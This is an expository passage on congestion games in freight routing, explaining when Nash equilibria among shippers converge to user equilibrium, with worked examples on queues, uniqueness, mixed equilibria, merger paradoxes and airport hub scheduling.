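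If the loads sum to 1, the sum of their squares is the Herfindahl index, a standard measure of how concentrated an industry is. Cominetti and colleagues note that the US Federal Trade Commission uses the index to evaluate mergers, and they use it to bound the inefficiency of a Nash equilibrium when all shippers have the same origin and destination. The largest share tends to zero exactly when the index does, because the index is at most the largest share and at least its square.

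Counting firms can therefore mislead. Suppose that 60 shippers use network A, where road 1 costs its own flow X and road 2 always costs 1. Ten of the shippers have 5 per cent of the traffic each, and the other fifty have 1 per cent each. Every shipper would like to put 1 − X on road 1, or its whole load if it has less than that. The fifty small shippers put everything on road 1, and the ten large ones hold some trucks back. The condition is

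X = 0.5 + 10(1 − X),

so X = 0.955, and the gap from the user equilibrium is 0.045. Sixty equal shippers would leave a gap of 0.016. The unequal sixty perform like 21 equal ones.

On this network the gap is always smaller than the largest load. If road 2 carries traffic, some shipper sends part of its load there. That shipper has 1 − X on road 1, which must be less than its whole load. So if no shipper has more than 5 per cent of the traffic, the gap is below 0.05, however many shippers there are.

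The condition on demand holds automatically when each shipper splits into copies, because the total never changes. It matters when firms enter with new traffic or take traffic away. If a pair's demand kept alternating between two levels, the flows would generally keep changing too, even with negligible shippers. When demand converges, a flow Y that meets the limiting demands may still not meet the demands of the current game, so the proof has to scale each pair's route flows by the ratio of current to limiting demand, which tends to 1. The first condition is almost redundant, because the number of shippers has to grow if some pair's demand stays positive while every load shrinks to zero.

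### Differentiable costs and finite slopes

Each of the theorem's assumptions does a particular job, and a model that violates one of them may lose only part of the result.

The conditions for Nash equilibrium contain the slope t′, unlike those for user equilibrium, and the convergence proof also needs the upper bound M on t′. If t′ is continuous, such a bound exists because the total load limits the range of flows. The proof still works if a convex cost curve has kinks, because a shipper's condition at a kink holds with some slope between those on the two sides, and M still bounds that slope. Queues whose delay grows without limit as the flow nears capacity are harder to handle, because no single M covers the whole range of flows.

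### Why convexity is for existence

A first-order condition identifies a shipper's best reply only if the bill is convex in the shipper's own flow. Wan derives this from the shape of the link cost. Suppose that the others send F over a link and the shipper considers changing its flow from x to y, where X = x + F. A convex curve lies above its tangent, so

y t(y + F) ≥ y t(X) + y(y − x) t′(X).

The product y(y − x) exceeds x(y − x) by (y − x)², which is never negative, and t′ is not negative either. Replacing the one product by the other gives

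y t(y + F) ≥ x t(X) + (y − x)[t(X) + x t′(X)].

The right-hand side is the tangent to the shipper's total cost at x. This cost lies above its tangents, so it is convex, and any routing that satisfies the first-order condition is a best reply. The argument requires t to be nondecreasing and convex. For user equilibrium, as Jacquot and Wan point out, it is enough that t is nondecreasing, because a negligible traveller's own routing does not change the cost of any link.

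If each shipper's cost is convex and the set of routings is bounded, Rosen's theorem of 1965 guarantees that the game has a Nash equilibrium. The proof that equilibria converge does not need convexity, because it uses only the fact that a shipper at its best reply cannot gain from a small change in routing, which is true for any smooth cost. Cominetti accordingly assumes convexity for the existence of equilibria but not for their convergence.

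If a shipper's total cost is not convex in its own flows, the shipper can satisfy its first-order condition without making its best choice. Suppose that two identical roads each have a unit cost of X²/(X² + 0.01), where X is the road's traffic. This cost climbs steeply at light traffic and then levels off just below 1. If a single shipper splits a load of 1 evenly, the result is a user equilibrium. The shipper's marginal costs are the same on both roads, so the variational inequality holds, and its total cost is 0.962. Putting 0.1 on one road and 0.9 on the other lowers the total to 0.939, because the lightly used road has a much lower unit cost.

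The trouble disappears as shippers get smaller. The second derivative of the bill x t(X) with respect to x is

2t′(X) + x t″(X).

A negative t″, meaning that the cost curve is flattening, is multiplied by the shipper's own flow x. If x is small enough, the first term outweighs it wherever t′ is not close to zero. In this example, with six or more equal shippers, every shipper's bill is convex whatever the others do. The assumption that link costs are convex therefore matters more for games with a few large players than for the limit.

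The sale link has to meet the same requirement. Its cost, −P(Q), is convex if the demand curve is a straight line or bends downwards. It is also enough for each firm's revenue to be a concave function of its own quantity, which is a weaker condition.

### Bounded demand

An assumption that bounds the flows is needed only when shippers choose their quantities, because fixed loads already bound them. If a good sold for 2 and the road cost 1 per unit at any volume, every shipper would always want to send more, and no equilibrium would exist for any N. The proof also uses boundedness to extract convergent subsequences of flows.

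A maximum quantity, beyond which the price is zero, deals with this. It is stronger than necessary, as a case with no such maximum shows. Let customers spend a fixed budget of 1 on the good, so that the price is 1/Q, and let the road cost Q as before. Supply and demand balance at Q = 1. A monopolist has no best quantity, since it collects the whole budget whatever it ships and would always prefer to ship less. It could never ship nothing, though, as it would then collect nothing. With two or more equal shippers there is an equilibrium, at

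Q = √((N − 1)/(N + 1)).

This is 0.577 for two shippers and 0.905 for ten, and it tends to 1. One member of the sequence has no Nash equilibrium, but this does not affect the limit.

### Strictly increasing costs

Strict monotonicity only ensures that the limit is unique. The proofs that Nash equilibria exist and that their limits are user equilibria do not use it. If costs are nondecreasing but not strictly increasing, user equilibria may have different flows, but they all have the same link costs, so the link costs in the sequence of Nash equilibria still converge.

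The flow also converges on any link whose own cost is strictly increasing, even if other links have constant costs, because the limiting cost corresponds to a single flow. Suppose that a load of 1 can use one road that costs 2X at flow X and two others that always cost 1. With N equal shippers, the flow on the first road is N/(2(N + 1)), which tends to one half. The rest of the traffic may divide between the other two roads in any way, and differently at each N. A planner can therefore use the theorem to predict the flow on the first road, but not on either of the others.

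Strictly increasing costs do not guarantee a unique Nash equilibrium on a general network. Cominetti and colleagues cite a 2009 paper by Bhaskar and others that found games of this kind with several equilibria. But if the slopes stay bounded, all the equilibria of the Nth game satisfy the inequality with the same K/N, so they converge to the same link flows as N grows.

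## Queueing links and multiple Nash equilibria

The convergence proof for a general network needs an upper bound on the slope of every link cost, and a queue has no such bound. Suppose a loading dock can serve C trucks an hour on average and X trucks an hour arrive. In the simplest random queue, which engineers call M/M/1, a truck spends an average of

t(X) = 1/(C − X)

hours at the dock, including its own service. The slope is 1/(C − X)², so both the delay and its slope grow without limit as X approaches C. The total cost X t(X) = X/(C − X) is also the average number of trucks at the dock.

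### Two docks

Take two docks with capacities 4 and 2, and a demand of 3. If the larger dock receives X, its spare capacity is 4 − X, and that of the smaller one is 2 − (3 − X) = X − 1. Commuters equalise the delays, which means equal spare capacity, so the user equilibrium is X = 2.5. For N equal shippers, the marginal costs must be equal:

1/(4 − X) + X/(N(4 − X)²) = 1/(X − 1) + (3 − X)/(N(X − 1)²).

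With N = 1 this reduces to 4/(4 − X)² = 2/(X − 1)², so X = 2.243. With N = 2 it becomes the cubic 2X³ − 17X² + 25X + 8 = 0, whose only root between 1 and 4 is 2.296.

| Shippers N | Flow on larger dock | Delay there | Delay on smaller dock | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.243 | 0.569 | 0.805 | 1.886 |
| 2 | 2.296 | 0.587 | 0.772 | 1.891 |
| 10 | 2.423 | 0.634 | 0.703 | 1.942 |
| 100 | 2.490 | 0.662 | 0.671 | 1.992 |
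| User equilibrium | 2.5 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 2 |

Shippers use the smaller dock more than commuters would. At the user equilibrium, the two docks have the same delay, and delay rises with traffic at the same rate at both. But the larger dock has five times the traffic, so when a shipper sends one more unit there, it adds five times as much delay to its own other traffic. For large N, the Nash equilibrium flow differs from the user equilibrium flow by about 1/N.

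### Rosen's condition

Haurie and Marcotte's 1985 proof relied on diagonal strict convexity, a condition that comes from Rosen (1965), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*. Write Kᵢ = t(X) + xᵢ t′(X) for shipper i's marginal cost on a link. The condition holds if there are positive weights pᵢ, one per shipper, such that for any two different flow patterns x and y

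Σ pᵢ [Kᵢ(y) − Kᵢ(x)](yᵢ − xᵢ) > 0, summed over shippers and links.

Roughly, marginal costs must on balance rise where shippers add traffic and fall where they withdraw it. This rules out a second equilibrium. If x and y were both equilibria, no shipper could gain by moving from x towards y or from y towards x. Multiply each shipper's changes in traffic between x and y by the changes in its marginal costs, then take the weighted sum over all shippers. The two equilibrium conditions would make this sum zero or negative, but the requirement on marginal costs makes it positive.

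A queue can break the condition. Let the shippers change their flows on a link by small amounts uᵢ that add up to U. With equal weights, the link contributes

t′(X)(Σ uᵢ² + U²) + t″(X) U Σ xᵢuᵢ

to the sum. The first part is never negative. The second part is negative when the total flow rises while the shipper with most of the traffic withdraws some, and on a nearly full queue t″ is enormous.

For example, suppose one shipper sends 9 trucks an hour to a dock with capacity 10, and a second sends none. The first shipper's marginal cost is 1 + 9 = 10, and the second's is 1. If the first then sends 0.1 fewer trucks an hour and the second sends 0.2 more, total traffic rises to 9.1. The first shipper's marginal cost rises to 12.1, although it sends less traffic than before, and the second's rises to 1.36. Multiplying each shipper's change in traffic by its change in marginal cost and adding the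 results gives −0.1 × 2.1 + 0.2 × 0.36 ≈ −0.14, so the sum is negative.

Other weights do not help, because as a queue with two shippers fills up, the condition can hold only where p₁x₁ = p₂x₂, and no single pair of weights satisfies this for every way of dividing the queue between them. Orda and colleagues showed in 1993 that if the two shippers' combined load is smaller than the capacity of every queue, some weights satisfy the condition and the equilibrium is unique on any network. They also showed that if the load can fill a queue, no weights satisfy the condition for that queue.

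Adding a second queue in parallel does not make the condition hold, because the second queue's terms stay bounded while those of the nearly full queue grow without limit. The two docks are an example, since a demand of 3 could exceed the smaller dock's capacity. With two equal shippers and equal weights, the condition already fails near the pattern in which one shipper sends its whole load of 1.5 to the smaller dock and the other sends 0.4 there.

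### Parallel queues still have one equilibrium

The two-road formulas relied on parallel links having a single equilibrium, which does not require Rosen's condition. Orda and colleagues needed only marginal costs that rise with a shipper's own flow and with the link's total flow. Their argument uses the fact that, at equilibrium, a shipper has the same marginal cost on every link it uses, which we call the shipper's level.

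Suppose there are two equilibria, A and B, and some links carry more traffic in B. A shipper whose level is no higher in B can't send more over any of these busier links, since its marginal cost there would exceed its level. A shipper whose level is higher in B must send at least as much as in A over every other link, where total traffic has not grown, to bring its marginal cost up to the new level. Since its load is fixed, it sends no more over the busier links combined than it did in A. No shipper therefore sends more over the busier links combined, which contradicts the assumption that they carry more traffic in B. The total flow on each link must therefore be the same in A and B, which implies that each shipper's own flows are the same too.

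Orda and colleagues also showed that, on two links, two shippers who take turns rerouting optimally end up at this equilibrium from any starting point. *Uniqueness, Proximity, and Scaling in Atomic Splittable Polymatroid Congestion Games* (Harks, 2026) extends the uniqueness result to shippers who also face caps on how much they can send over groups of links, provided that the caps satisfy a diminishing-returns condition.

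### N shippers as one decision maker

The convergence proof in the 2011 paper by Altman and colleagues does not use Rosen's condition. It starts from the condition found earlier for a general network, that the N copies of shipper i, with combined flow xᵢ on a link, face a marginal cost of t(X) + xᵢ t′(X)/N.

This is also the marginal cost for a single decision maker who controls the whole load of shipper i, takes the other groups' flows as given, and minimises

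Σ [(1/N) xᵢ t(X) + ((N − 1)/N) ∫₀^X t(z) dz], summed over the links.

The derivative of the first term is (t + xᵢt′)/N and that of the second is (N − 1)t/N, so they sum to t + xᵢt′/N, as required. Altman and colleagues call the expression a local potential. It weights the group's total travel time by 1/N and Beckmann's integral by (N − 1)/N.

If all shippers have the same origin and destination, there is only one group, and the expression is the one Cominetti and colleagues found, divided by N. On network A it gives N/(N + 1), as before. With several groups, each has its own objective, so the groups still play a game with as many players as there were original shippers, however large N is.

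Altman and colleagues' theorem covers three senses of convergence:

- If a sequence of Nash equilibria, one for each N, has a convergent subsequence, its limit is a user equilibrium.
- For large N, the user equilibrium is an approximate equilibrium of the game with N copies.
- For large N, a Nash equilibrium of that game is approximately a user equilibrium.

The two docks illustrate all three. The flows in the table approach 2.5. If ten shippers follow the user equilibrium, each has a cost of 0.2, and a shipper that deviates alone can save 0.002, or 1 per cent. At the Nash equilibrium with ten shippers, the smaller dock is 0.069 hours slower than the larger one, so a commuter at the smaller dock could cut their delay by about a tenth by switching. With a hundred shippers, the difference is 0.009 hours.

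### The slope near capacity

The last step of the 2011 proof applies a general approximation theorem, on the grounds that the local potential converges uniformly to Beckmann's integral, meaning at the same rate for all flows. This step needs more justification for queues, because the convergence is uniform only on a range of flows that stops short of the capacity C. The two objectives differ by 1/N times the gap between X/(C − X) and the integral, which is the logarithm of C/(C − X), and this gap grows without bound as X approaches C.

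When all shippers are equal and share an origin and a destination, their total cost at a Nash equilibrium is at most W, the total cost at user equilibrium, by a result from the two-road section. Each queue contributes X/(C − X) to the total cost, so this quantity is also at most W, and X is at most C W/(1 + W). At the two docks W is 2, so both docks keep at least a third of their capacity free for every N. The slopes are bounded on this range, so the proof for a general network applies.

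With several origin-destination pairs, a Nash equilibrium can have a higher total cost than the user equilibrium, so the user equilibrium cost cannot be used as an upper bound. The flows still stay clear of capacity if the shippers' combined loads are less than the capacity of every queue. Otherwise, the proof needs another way to show this.

### Counting shippers is not enough

The ratio of a shipper's self-imposed cost to the delay itself is

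x t′(X)/t(X) = x/(C − X).

The ratio x/(C − X) is the average number of trucks a shipper has at the dock, because it sends x trucks an hour and each spends 1/(C − X) hours there. Shippers therefore behave like commuters if they rarely have another truck of their own in the same queue.

Even a hundred shippers can be too few to bring marginal cost close to the delay. If they are equal and together use 99 units of a capacity of 100, there are 99 trucks at the dock on average, 0.99 for each shipper, and each shipper's marginal cost is almost twice the delay.

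This has a large effect on delays. Suppose that the shippers can also use a bypass that always takes one hour, and that they have more traffic than the dock can take. Commuters would use the dock until the delay there was one hour, at X = 99. A hundred equal shippers stop when

1/(100 − X) + X/(100(100 − X)²) = 1,

which gives X = 98.4. A planner who predicted 99 would be off by only 0.6 per cent in the flow, but the delay at the dock is 0.62 hours instead of one. It would take about 1,800 equal shippers to bring the delay within 5 per cent of the user equilibrium's.

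For a fixed network and total load, the spare capacity at the user equilibrium is fixed, so the gap always closes as the number of shippers grows. It need not close if the traffic grows with the number of shippers. Suppose the demand at the docks with capacities 4 and 2 is 6 − 1/N, so that the total spare capacity is 1/N. Each shipper's share of the total load still goes to zero, and the flows approach 4 and 2. But each shipper's load shrinks at the same rate as the spare capacity, so the extra delay it imposes on itself never becomes small relative to the delay. For any large N, the delay at the smaller dock stays about 1.4 times that at the larger one, while commuters would keep the two equal. The theorem does not apply because the limiting demand would fill both docks, leaving no user equilibrium with finite delays.

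### When the Nash equilibrium is unique

On networks other than parallel links, whether the equilibrium is unique depends on the shape of the network, the shape of the cost curves and the mix of shippers. Orda and colleagues proved that the equilibrium is unique on any network if all shippers have the same load, origin and destination, and link costs are increasing and convex. This result applies to N identical copies of a single shipper, for every N.

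In *Topological Uniqueness of the Nash Equilibrium for Selfish Routing with Atomic Users*, Richman and Shimkin (2007) found exactly which networks with one origin and one destination guarantee a unique equilibrium for shippers of any size and all convex costs. They allow each shipper to have its own cost function on a link. The networks that qualify are nearly parallel, meaning that the routes run between two hubs without meeting, and the origin and destination are either at the hubs or somewhere along the routes. Chains of these networks also qualify, but even a small road grid usually does not.

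Cost curves that do not bend too sharply give uniqueness on every network. Altman, Başar and colleagues (2002), in *Competitive Routing in Networks With Polynomial Costs*, verified Rosen's condition for link costs of the form aX^p + b, which road planners often use. The condition holds for any number of shippers if p is at most 3. Harks (2026), in *Monotonicity, Uniqueness and Frank-Wolfe Dynamics in Atomic Splittable Congestion Games*, has since found the exact threshold. With n shippers, the equilibrium is unique on every network if marginal costs increase strictly and

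X t″(X) ≤ [2(n + 1)/(n − 1)] t′(X)

at every flow. If a family of cost functions violates this, and one may rescale its members and add constants to them, then some network with costs from the family has more than one equilibrium.

For power functions, the threshold allows exponents up to 7 with two shippers, 5 with three, and 3 with any number. The usual highway formula has an exponent of 4, so it is within the threshold for up to five shippers. For a queue, the inequality holds when the load is below (n + 1)/(2n) of capacity, which is 75 per cent for two shippers, 55 per cent for ten, and close to 50 per cent for a large number.

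It looks odd that the guarantee weakens as shippers become more numerous, when their flows are supposed to be approaching a unique user equilibrium. The explanation is that the threshold has to cover every division of the traffic, and the worst case is a link on which one shipper has everything and the others have nothing. This can't happen on a busy link if all shippers are small. Let R be the square root of the sum of the squared flows xᵢ on a link. In the expression used above to test Rosen's condition, Σ xᵢuᵢ is at most R times the square root of Σ uᵢ², and it follows that the expression is positive whenever

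R t″(X) < 2t′(X).

If each shipper is split into N equal shippers, R shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N. So if every link's slope is bounded below by a positive number and its curvature t″ is bounded above, the Nash equilibrium is unique on any network once N is large enough. For a queue, the inequality becomes R < C − X, which again compares the size of the shippers with the spare capacity.

### Two equilibria on one network

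In the first examples of multiple equilibria, shippers had different costs on the same link. Bhaskar, Fleischer and colleagues, in *Equilibria of Atomic Flow Games are not Unique*, found the first examples in which all shippers on a link have the same delay.

If a shipper moves flow from one side of a loop in the network to the other, and the total flow on each link of the loop either changes in the same direction as the shipper's flow or stays the same, then the shipper's marginal cost rises on the side where it added flow and falls on the side it left. The shipper therefore cannot be minimizing its cost both before and after the change, so no shipper's flow can change in this way between two equilibria. With two shippers, multiple equilibria are possible only if the network contains a version of four nodes that are all linked to one another.

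Their example has this shape, with a direct road and two side routes joined by a middle link. The two players have loads of about 1,425 and 285. In one equilibrium, the larger player sends 500 over each side route and the smaller one sends 100 over the route that uses the middle link. In the other, these flows are 504 and 95.

Two of the links have a delay curve whose slope jumps from 0.17 to 0.55 at a flow of 599.34. Each carries a total flow of 600 in one equilibrium and 599 in the other. An extra unit of the larger player's flow on such a link increases the total delay of that player's existing flow there by 275 above the jump and by 85 below it. No link's delay differs by more than 0.3 per cent between the two equilibria.

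Multiple equilibria can also occur when each player has a small share of the traffic. Bhaskar and colleagues' second example has two equilibria with 200 players, the largest of which has just over 1 per cent of the traffic. The total flow on each link differs by at most 10 units between the equilibria, and the busiest link carries about 414 million. Individual players' flows differ more. On one link, a player's flow falls from 405 to 282, and the other players offset the change almost exactly. The curves in this example also have sharp bends, so their curvature has no finite bound and the argument for uniqueness at large N does not apply.

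### Why the limit survives

The convergence theorem still holds when there are several Nash equilibria at each N, because its error bound K/N applies to all of them. Even if a sequence switches between kinds of equilibrium as N grows, any limit it has is a user equilibrium.

In the first example of Bhaskar and colleagues, every link cost is strictly increasing, so the link flows have only one possible limit. The middle link carries 444 in the user equilibrium, but only 100 and 95 in the two Nash equilibria of the original two-player game. If ten copies replace each player, there is an equilibrium with about 324 on the middle link. The user equilibrium predicts the original two players' routes badly mainly because it is far from both Nash equilibria, and the difference between those two equilibria matters little.

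When shippers have their own cost functions, however, there may be several limits. In an example of Richman and Shimkin, three shippers with loads of 6, 4 and 4 share a network of five links, and each has two routes. In one equilibrium all three use their first route, and in another all three use their second. Both patterns remain equilibria when N copies replace each shipper. In the first pattern, for example, the third shipper's copies have a marginal cost of 12 + 8/N on the route they use and 21 on the alternative. The cost of the used route is even lower without the self-imposed part, so the pattern is also a user equilibrium, as is the second. A sequence that takes the first pattern for odd N and the second for even N does not converge, although both of its limit points are user equilibria.

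## One shipper that stays large

The convergence theorem assumes that the largest load shrinks to zero, but in many markets it does not. A national haulier may keep 40 per cent of the traffic for decades while hundreds of small firms split the rest. The flows still converge as the number of small firms grows, but not necessarily to the user equilibrium. Their limit is the user equilibrium in only one of networks A and B.

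Suppose that in both networks one shipper keeps a share s of the total demand of 1, while ever smaller shippers divide the remaining 1 − s. In the limit, the small shippers choose roads as commuters do, while the large one still takes into account the congestion it causes for its own shipments.

### Network A: no one left to fill the gap

On network A, road 1 costs its own flow X and road 2 always costs 1. Every small shipper uses road 1, because X stays below 1, and this puts 1 − s on the road. If the large shipper adds x, the flow is X = 1 − s + x, and it stops adding trucks when X + x = 1. So x = s/2, half of its load, and

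X = 1 − s/2.

With s = 0.4, the flow on road 1 is 0.8, whereas commuters would produce a flow of 1. Adding more small shippers does not close this gap. The flow already reaches its limit with three equal small shippers, because each sends its full 0.2 on road 1 and splitting them further changes nothing.

The small shippers have a cost of 0.8 per truck. The large shipper, with half its trucks on each road, has an average cost of 0.9. Both are below the user equilibrium cost of 1, but the small shippers benefit more from the large shipper's restraint than it does. A small shipper therefore gains from having a large one on the network but would lose by merging with it.

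### Network B: small shippers refill the road

On network B, road 1 costs x₁ and road 2 costs x₂ + 1/2. At user equilibrium the flows are 0.75 and 0.25, and both roads cost 0.75. If some small shippers use each road, the two roads must cost the same, so the total flows are still 0.75 and 0.25. The large shipper then has only its self-imposed costs to balance. Both cost functions have slope 1, so its self-imposed cost on each road equals its own flow there, and it puts s/2 on each.

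When s = 0.4, the large shipper sends 0.2 over each road, whereas it would send 0.3 over road 1 and 0.1 over road 2 if it behaved like the average commuter. The small shippers respond by splitting 0.55 to 0.05 instead of 0.45 to 0.15. This puts back the 0.1 that the large shipper took off road 1, so the total flows equal the user equilibrium and everyone's travel cost is 0.75.

This works as long as half of the large load fits into the 0.25 on road 2, which means for every s up to 1/2. Above that, all the small shippers are on road 1 and none remain to switch. The flow on road 1 is then 1 − s + x, road 2 carries only the large shipper's s − x, and its marginal costs are equal when

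x₁ + x = x₂ + 1/2 + (s − x).

This gives x = 0.75s − 0.125, and so

x₁ = 0.875 − 0.25s.

The flow falls from 0.75 at s = 1/2 to 0.625, the system optimum, when the large shipper has everything.

| Large share s | A: flow on road 1 | A: cost to small | A: cost to large | B: flow on road 1 | B: cost to small | B: cost to large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
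| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.675 | 0.675 | 0.736 |
| 1 | 0.5 | – | 0.75 | 0.625 | – | 0.719 |

The results differ between the networks because of where the small traffic is. On network A, it is all on road 1 already, so when the large shipper withdraws trucks from that road, there is no small traffic on road 2 to replace them. On network B, some of the small traffic is on road 2 and switches to road 1.

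Wan found the threshold for any set of parallel roads with one large shipper. The large shipper wants the cost it imposes on itself to be equal on every road it uses, so it divides its load s in inverse proportion to the slopes of the roads' cost functions. If its load on each road is at most the user equilibrium flow there, the small shippers make up the rest and the total flows do not change. Let w be a road's flow at user equilibrium, W the common cost at that equilibrium, and D the sum of 1/t′(w) over the roads in use. The large shipper's loads are small enough if s is at most D times the smallest w t′(w) on these roads. The large shipper must also have no reason to start using an empty road, so s can be at most D(t(0) − W) for each empty road.

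On network B, D is 2 and the smallest w t′(w) is 0.25, which gives a threshold of 1/2. On network A, the empty road costs exactly W, so the threshold is zero and even a tiny permanent share changes the flow. In an example of Wan's with road costs of X + 10 and 10X + 1, the threshold is one tenth of the traffic. Above the threshold, the small shippers' average cost, the large shipper's average cost and the total cost all fall as s grows.

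### Mixed equilibrium

Both examples reach a mixed equilibrium, with one large shipper balancing marginal costs and everyone else balancing link costs. The idea goes back to Harker (1988), *Multiple Equilibrium Behaviors on Networks*, in which each origin-destination pair either behaves like commuters or routes its traffic cooperatively. Harker intended the model for freight as well as urban traffic. In *Mixed equilibrium (ME) for multiclass routing games*, Boulogne, Altman and colleagues (2002) studied networks shared by "group users", who noticeably affect the load, and individual users, who do not. They proved that an equilibrium exists and also allowed for side constraints on the users' choices.

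Let z be the small traffic on a link and x the flow of a large shipper. The two kinds of condition fit into one variational inequality:

Σ t(X)(z′ − z) + Σ [t(X) + x t′(X)](y − x) ≥ 0.

The first sum runs over links and the second over links and large shippers. Here z′ and y are any other routings of the same loads. Without large shippers this is the condition for user equilibrium, and without small traffic it is the condition for Nash equilibrium.

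Wan proved that games with finitely many shippers converge to this mixed equilibrium when some shippers keep fixed loads and the largest load among the others, δ, goes to zero. The flow of each fixed shipper and the combined flow of the others converge to their equilibrium values. Costs converge too, and the cost of every vanishing shipper approaches that of a commuter.

Wan's proof follows the 1985 one. It keeps the fixed shippers' self-imposed costs on the left of the inequality and moves those of the vanishing shippers to the right, where they total at most 2δMR. Here M is the steepest slope and R is the number of roads. As δ goes to zero, the inequality becomes the condition for mixed equilibrium.

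Wan's theorem covers parallel roads with strictly increasing, convex costs, where there is only one mixed equilibrium. On a general network, the same steps show that every limit of a subsequence is a mixed equilibrium, but there may be several. By contrast, when all shippers shrink, every Nash equilibrium approaches the same user equilibrium. A shipper that stays large keeps its self-imposed cost in the limit, so several equilibria remain possible. Nearly parallel networks guarantee a single Nash equilibrium, and Shimkin reports that this result also holds for mixtures of large and negligible users.

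### A merger that costs everyone money

Wan proves that on parallel roads, whenever large shippers change the total flows, every shipper, large or small, has a lower cost than at user equilibrium. This result can fail when there is a second origin-destination pair.

Catoni and Pallottino (1991) showed with numerical examples, in *Technical Note—Traffic Equilibrium Paradoxes*, that total cost does not always fall when fewer players compete. They had route guidance in mind, since a service that steers its subscribers' cars is a large player among individual drivers. Cominetti and colleagues built on these examples, and one of the resulting networks is small enough to work through by hand.

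Two groups, each with one unit of traffic, can use a shared road whose cost equals its total flow. Group 1 also has a private road that always costs 1.9, and group 2 has one that always costs 2.8. Group 1 consists of negligible shippers throughout. Group 2 starts the same way, then merges into a single firm.

| | Group 1 on shared road | Group 2 on shared road | Cost to group 1 | Cost to group 2 | Total cost |
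|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 2 is many small shippers | 0.9 | 1 | 1.90 | 1.90 | 3.80 |
| Group 2 is one firm | 1 | 0.9 | 1.90 | 1.99 | 3.89 |
| System optimum | 0 | 1 | 1.90 | 1.00 | 2.90 |

Before the merger, group 1 uses the shared road until its travel cost reaches 1.9. The merged firm moves a tenth of its load to its private road because its last trucks on the shared road slow its others. Group 1 immediately fills the space, as the small shippers do on network B, so the shared road is as slow as before. The firm's travel cost on that tenth rises from 1.9 to 2.8. On network B, the large shipper's detour added nothing to its cost because both roads had the same travel cost. Here the detour adds 0.09 to the firm's total cost and benefits no one.

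The firm cannot correct this on its own. With all of group 1 on the shared road, bringing the firm's last 0.1 back would raise the road's cost to 2 for its whole load and its bill from 1.99 to 2.00. If the firm could announce its routing first and let group 1 respond, it would send everything over the shared road, a tenth of group 1 would leave, and the bill would be 1.90. Cominetti and colleagues consider this objection and reject it, because in a Nash equilibrium each player responds to the flows the others have chosen. It therefore matters a good deal whether a firm with many small rivals moves first. Splitting the firm into two equal firms would also work. Each would have a self-imposed cost of 0.5 on the shared road, and since 1.9 + 0.5 is less than 2.8, both would stay there.

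The example also showed that large players can do worse than 4/3 of the optimum, the worst case for user equilibrium with straight-line costs. Two papers from 2005, one co-written by Correa and Stier-Moses, had claimed that they could not. The ratio in the example is 3.89/2.90, or 1.341. Cominetti and colleagues raise it to 1.343 by adjusting the constants, and they find that the ratio stays above 4/3 when 94 equal shippers replace the commuters. Their upper bound for any mixture of players with straight-line costs is 3/2.

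Another of their examples has two large shippers and no commuters. Shipper 1 has a load of 2 and a private road whose cost per unit equals its flow. Shipper 2 has a load of 3 and a private road whose cost per unit is twice its flow. Both can also use a shared road whose cost per unit equals its total flow. At user equilibrium, shipper 1 doesn't use the shared road, all three roads cost 2 per unit, and the total cost is 10, which is also the system optimum.

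With 2 units on its private road, however, shipper 1 has a marginal cost of 4 there and only 2 on the shared road, where it has no trucks of its own to delay. It therefore moves 0.52 units to the shared road, which then carries 2.43 units instead of 2. Shipper 1's cost falls from 4 to 3.46, shipper 2's rises from 6 to 7.02, and the total rises from 10 to 10.48. With ten copies of each shipper the total is 10.02, so the loss disappears quickly as the shippers get smaller.

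### Why identical shippers are safe

When shippers of equal size share an origin and destination, the total cost at their Nash equilibrium is never higher than at the user equilibrium. Their equilibrium minimises a weighted average of total cost and Beckmann's integral. The user equilibrium already has the lowest possible integral, so if the Nash equilibrium had a higher total cost, its weighted average would be higher too, and it would not be the minimum.

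For unequal shippers with straight-line costs t(X) = qX + r, Cominetti and colleagues supply a function that shows where the argument breaks. The equilibrium minimises

(Beckmann's integral) + ½ Σ q x²,

where the sum runs over links and large shippers. The second term is a penalty on each large shipper's own flow x. If the shippers are identical, they split alike, Σ x² is X²/N, and the penalty falls on the total flow, which is what causes congestion. If they are not, the penalty can push a firm off a road that other traffic will fill again, or onto a road where the delay falls on somebody else. Both happened above.

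Cominetti and colleagues extend the result to shippers with unequal loads, provided that they share an origin and destination and every shipper uses every link that any of them uses. But the shippers must have the same routes available. In the example with loads of 2 and 3, ten copies of each shipper still incur a slightly higher cost than commuters would.

Even on parallel roads, a merger can raise its members' costs if another large shipper is present. In Wan's example, the road costs are X + 10 and 10X + 1, and one shipper has half the traffic. If negligible shippers carry the other half, their cost is 8.27 per unit. If they merge into a second large shipper, their cost rises to 8.45. The merger lowers the first shipper's cost from 9.36 to 8.45 and also lowers the average cost across the network. All these costs are below the user equilibrium cost of 10.09.

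It is hard to say how often a merger would raise total cost in practice. Cominetti and colleagues carefully constructed their instances, and they expect route guidance to lower delays on real networks most of the time.

### Do dominant airlines hold flights back?

Economists have studied large players most closely at airports. Most US airports let aircraft queue for the runway in order of arrival, and landing fees rise with an aircraft's weight but don't vary by time of day (Molnar 2013, *Congesting the commons*). In June 2007, airlines scheduled an average of 62 departures from Newark between 8 and 9 in the morning, and an average of 43 took off within the hour. Continental, which had its hub there, had scheduled 79 per cent of the 62 departures, so most of the delay its flights caused fell on its own aircraft.

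An airline that took this delay into account would schedule fewer flights at its peak. Whether the queue would then shrink depends on the competitive fringe, the small airlines with a few flights each. *Atomistic Congestion Tolls at Concentrated Airports?* has a simple model. A flight earns a fixed amount V before delays, and delay costs each flight c(F), which rises with the total number of flights F. Fringe airlines add flights until c(F) = V. If the hub airline cancels a flight, the fringe adds one, so F doesn't change. This is network A with an unlimited supply of small traffic on road 2, where taking road 2 means not flying.

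A hub airline that took the fringe's schedule as given would cancel peak flights to reduce delays for its others. Because the fringe would fill every gap, delays would not fall, and the hub would keep cancelling until it had no peak flights left. The mixed equilibrium can therefore describe a hub only if its flights are worth more than the fringe's, for example because they connect with one another. If they are worth d more, the hub stops cancelling when the delay cost that one of its flights adds to its own f flights, f c′(F), has fallen to d. The total F is still the commuters' total.

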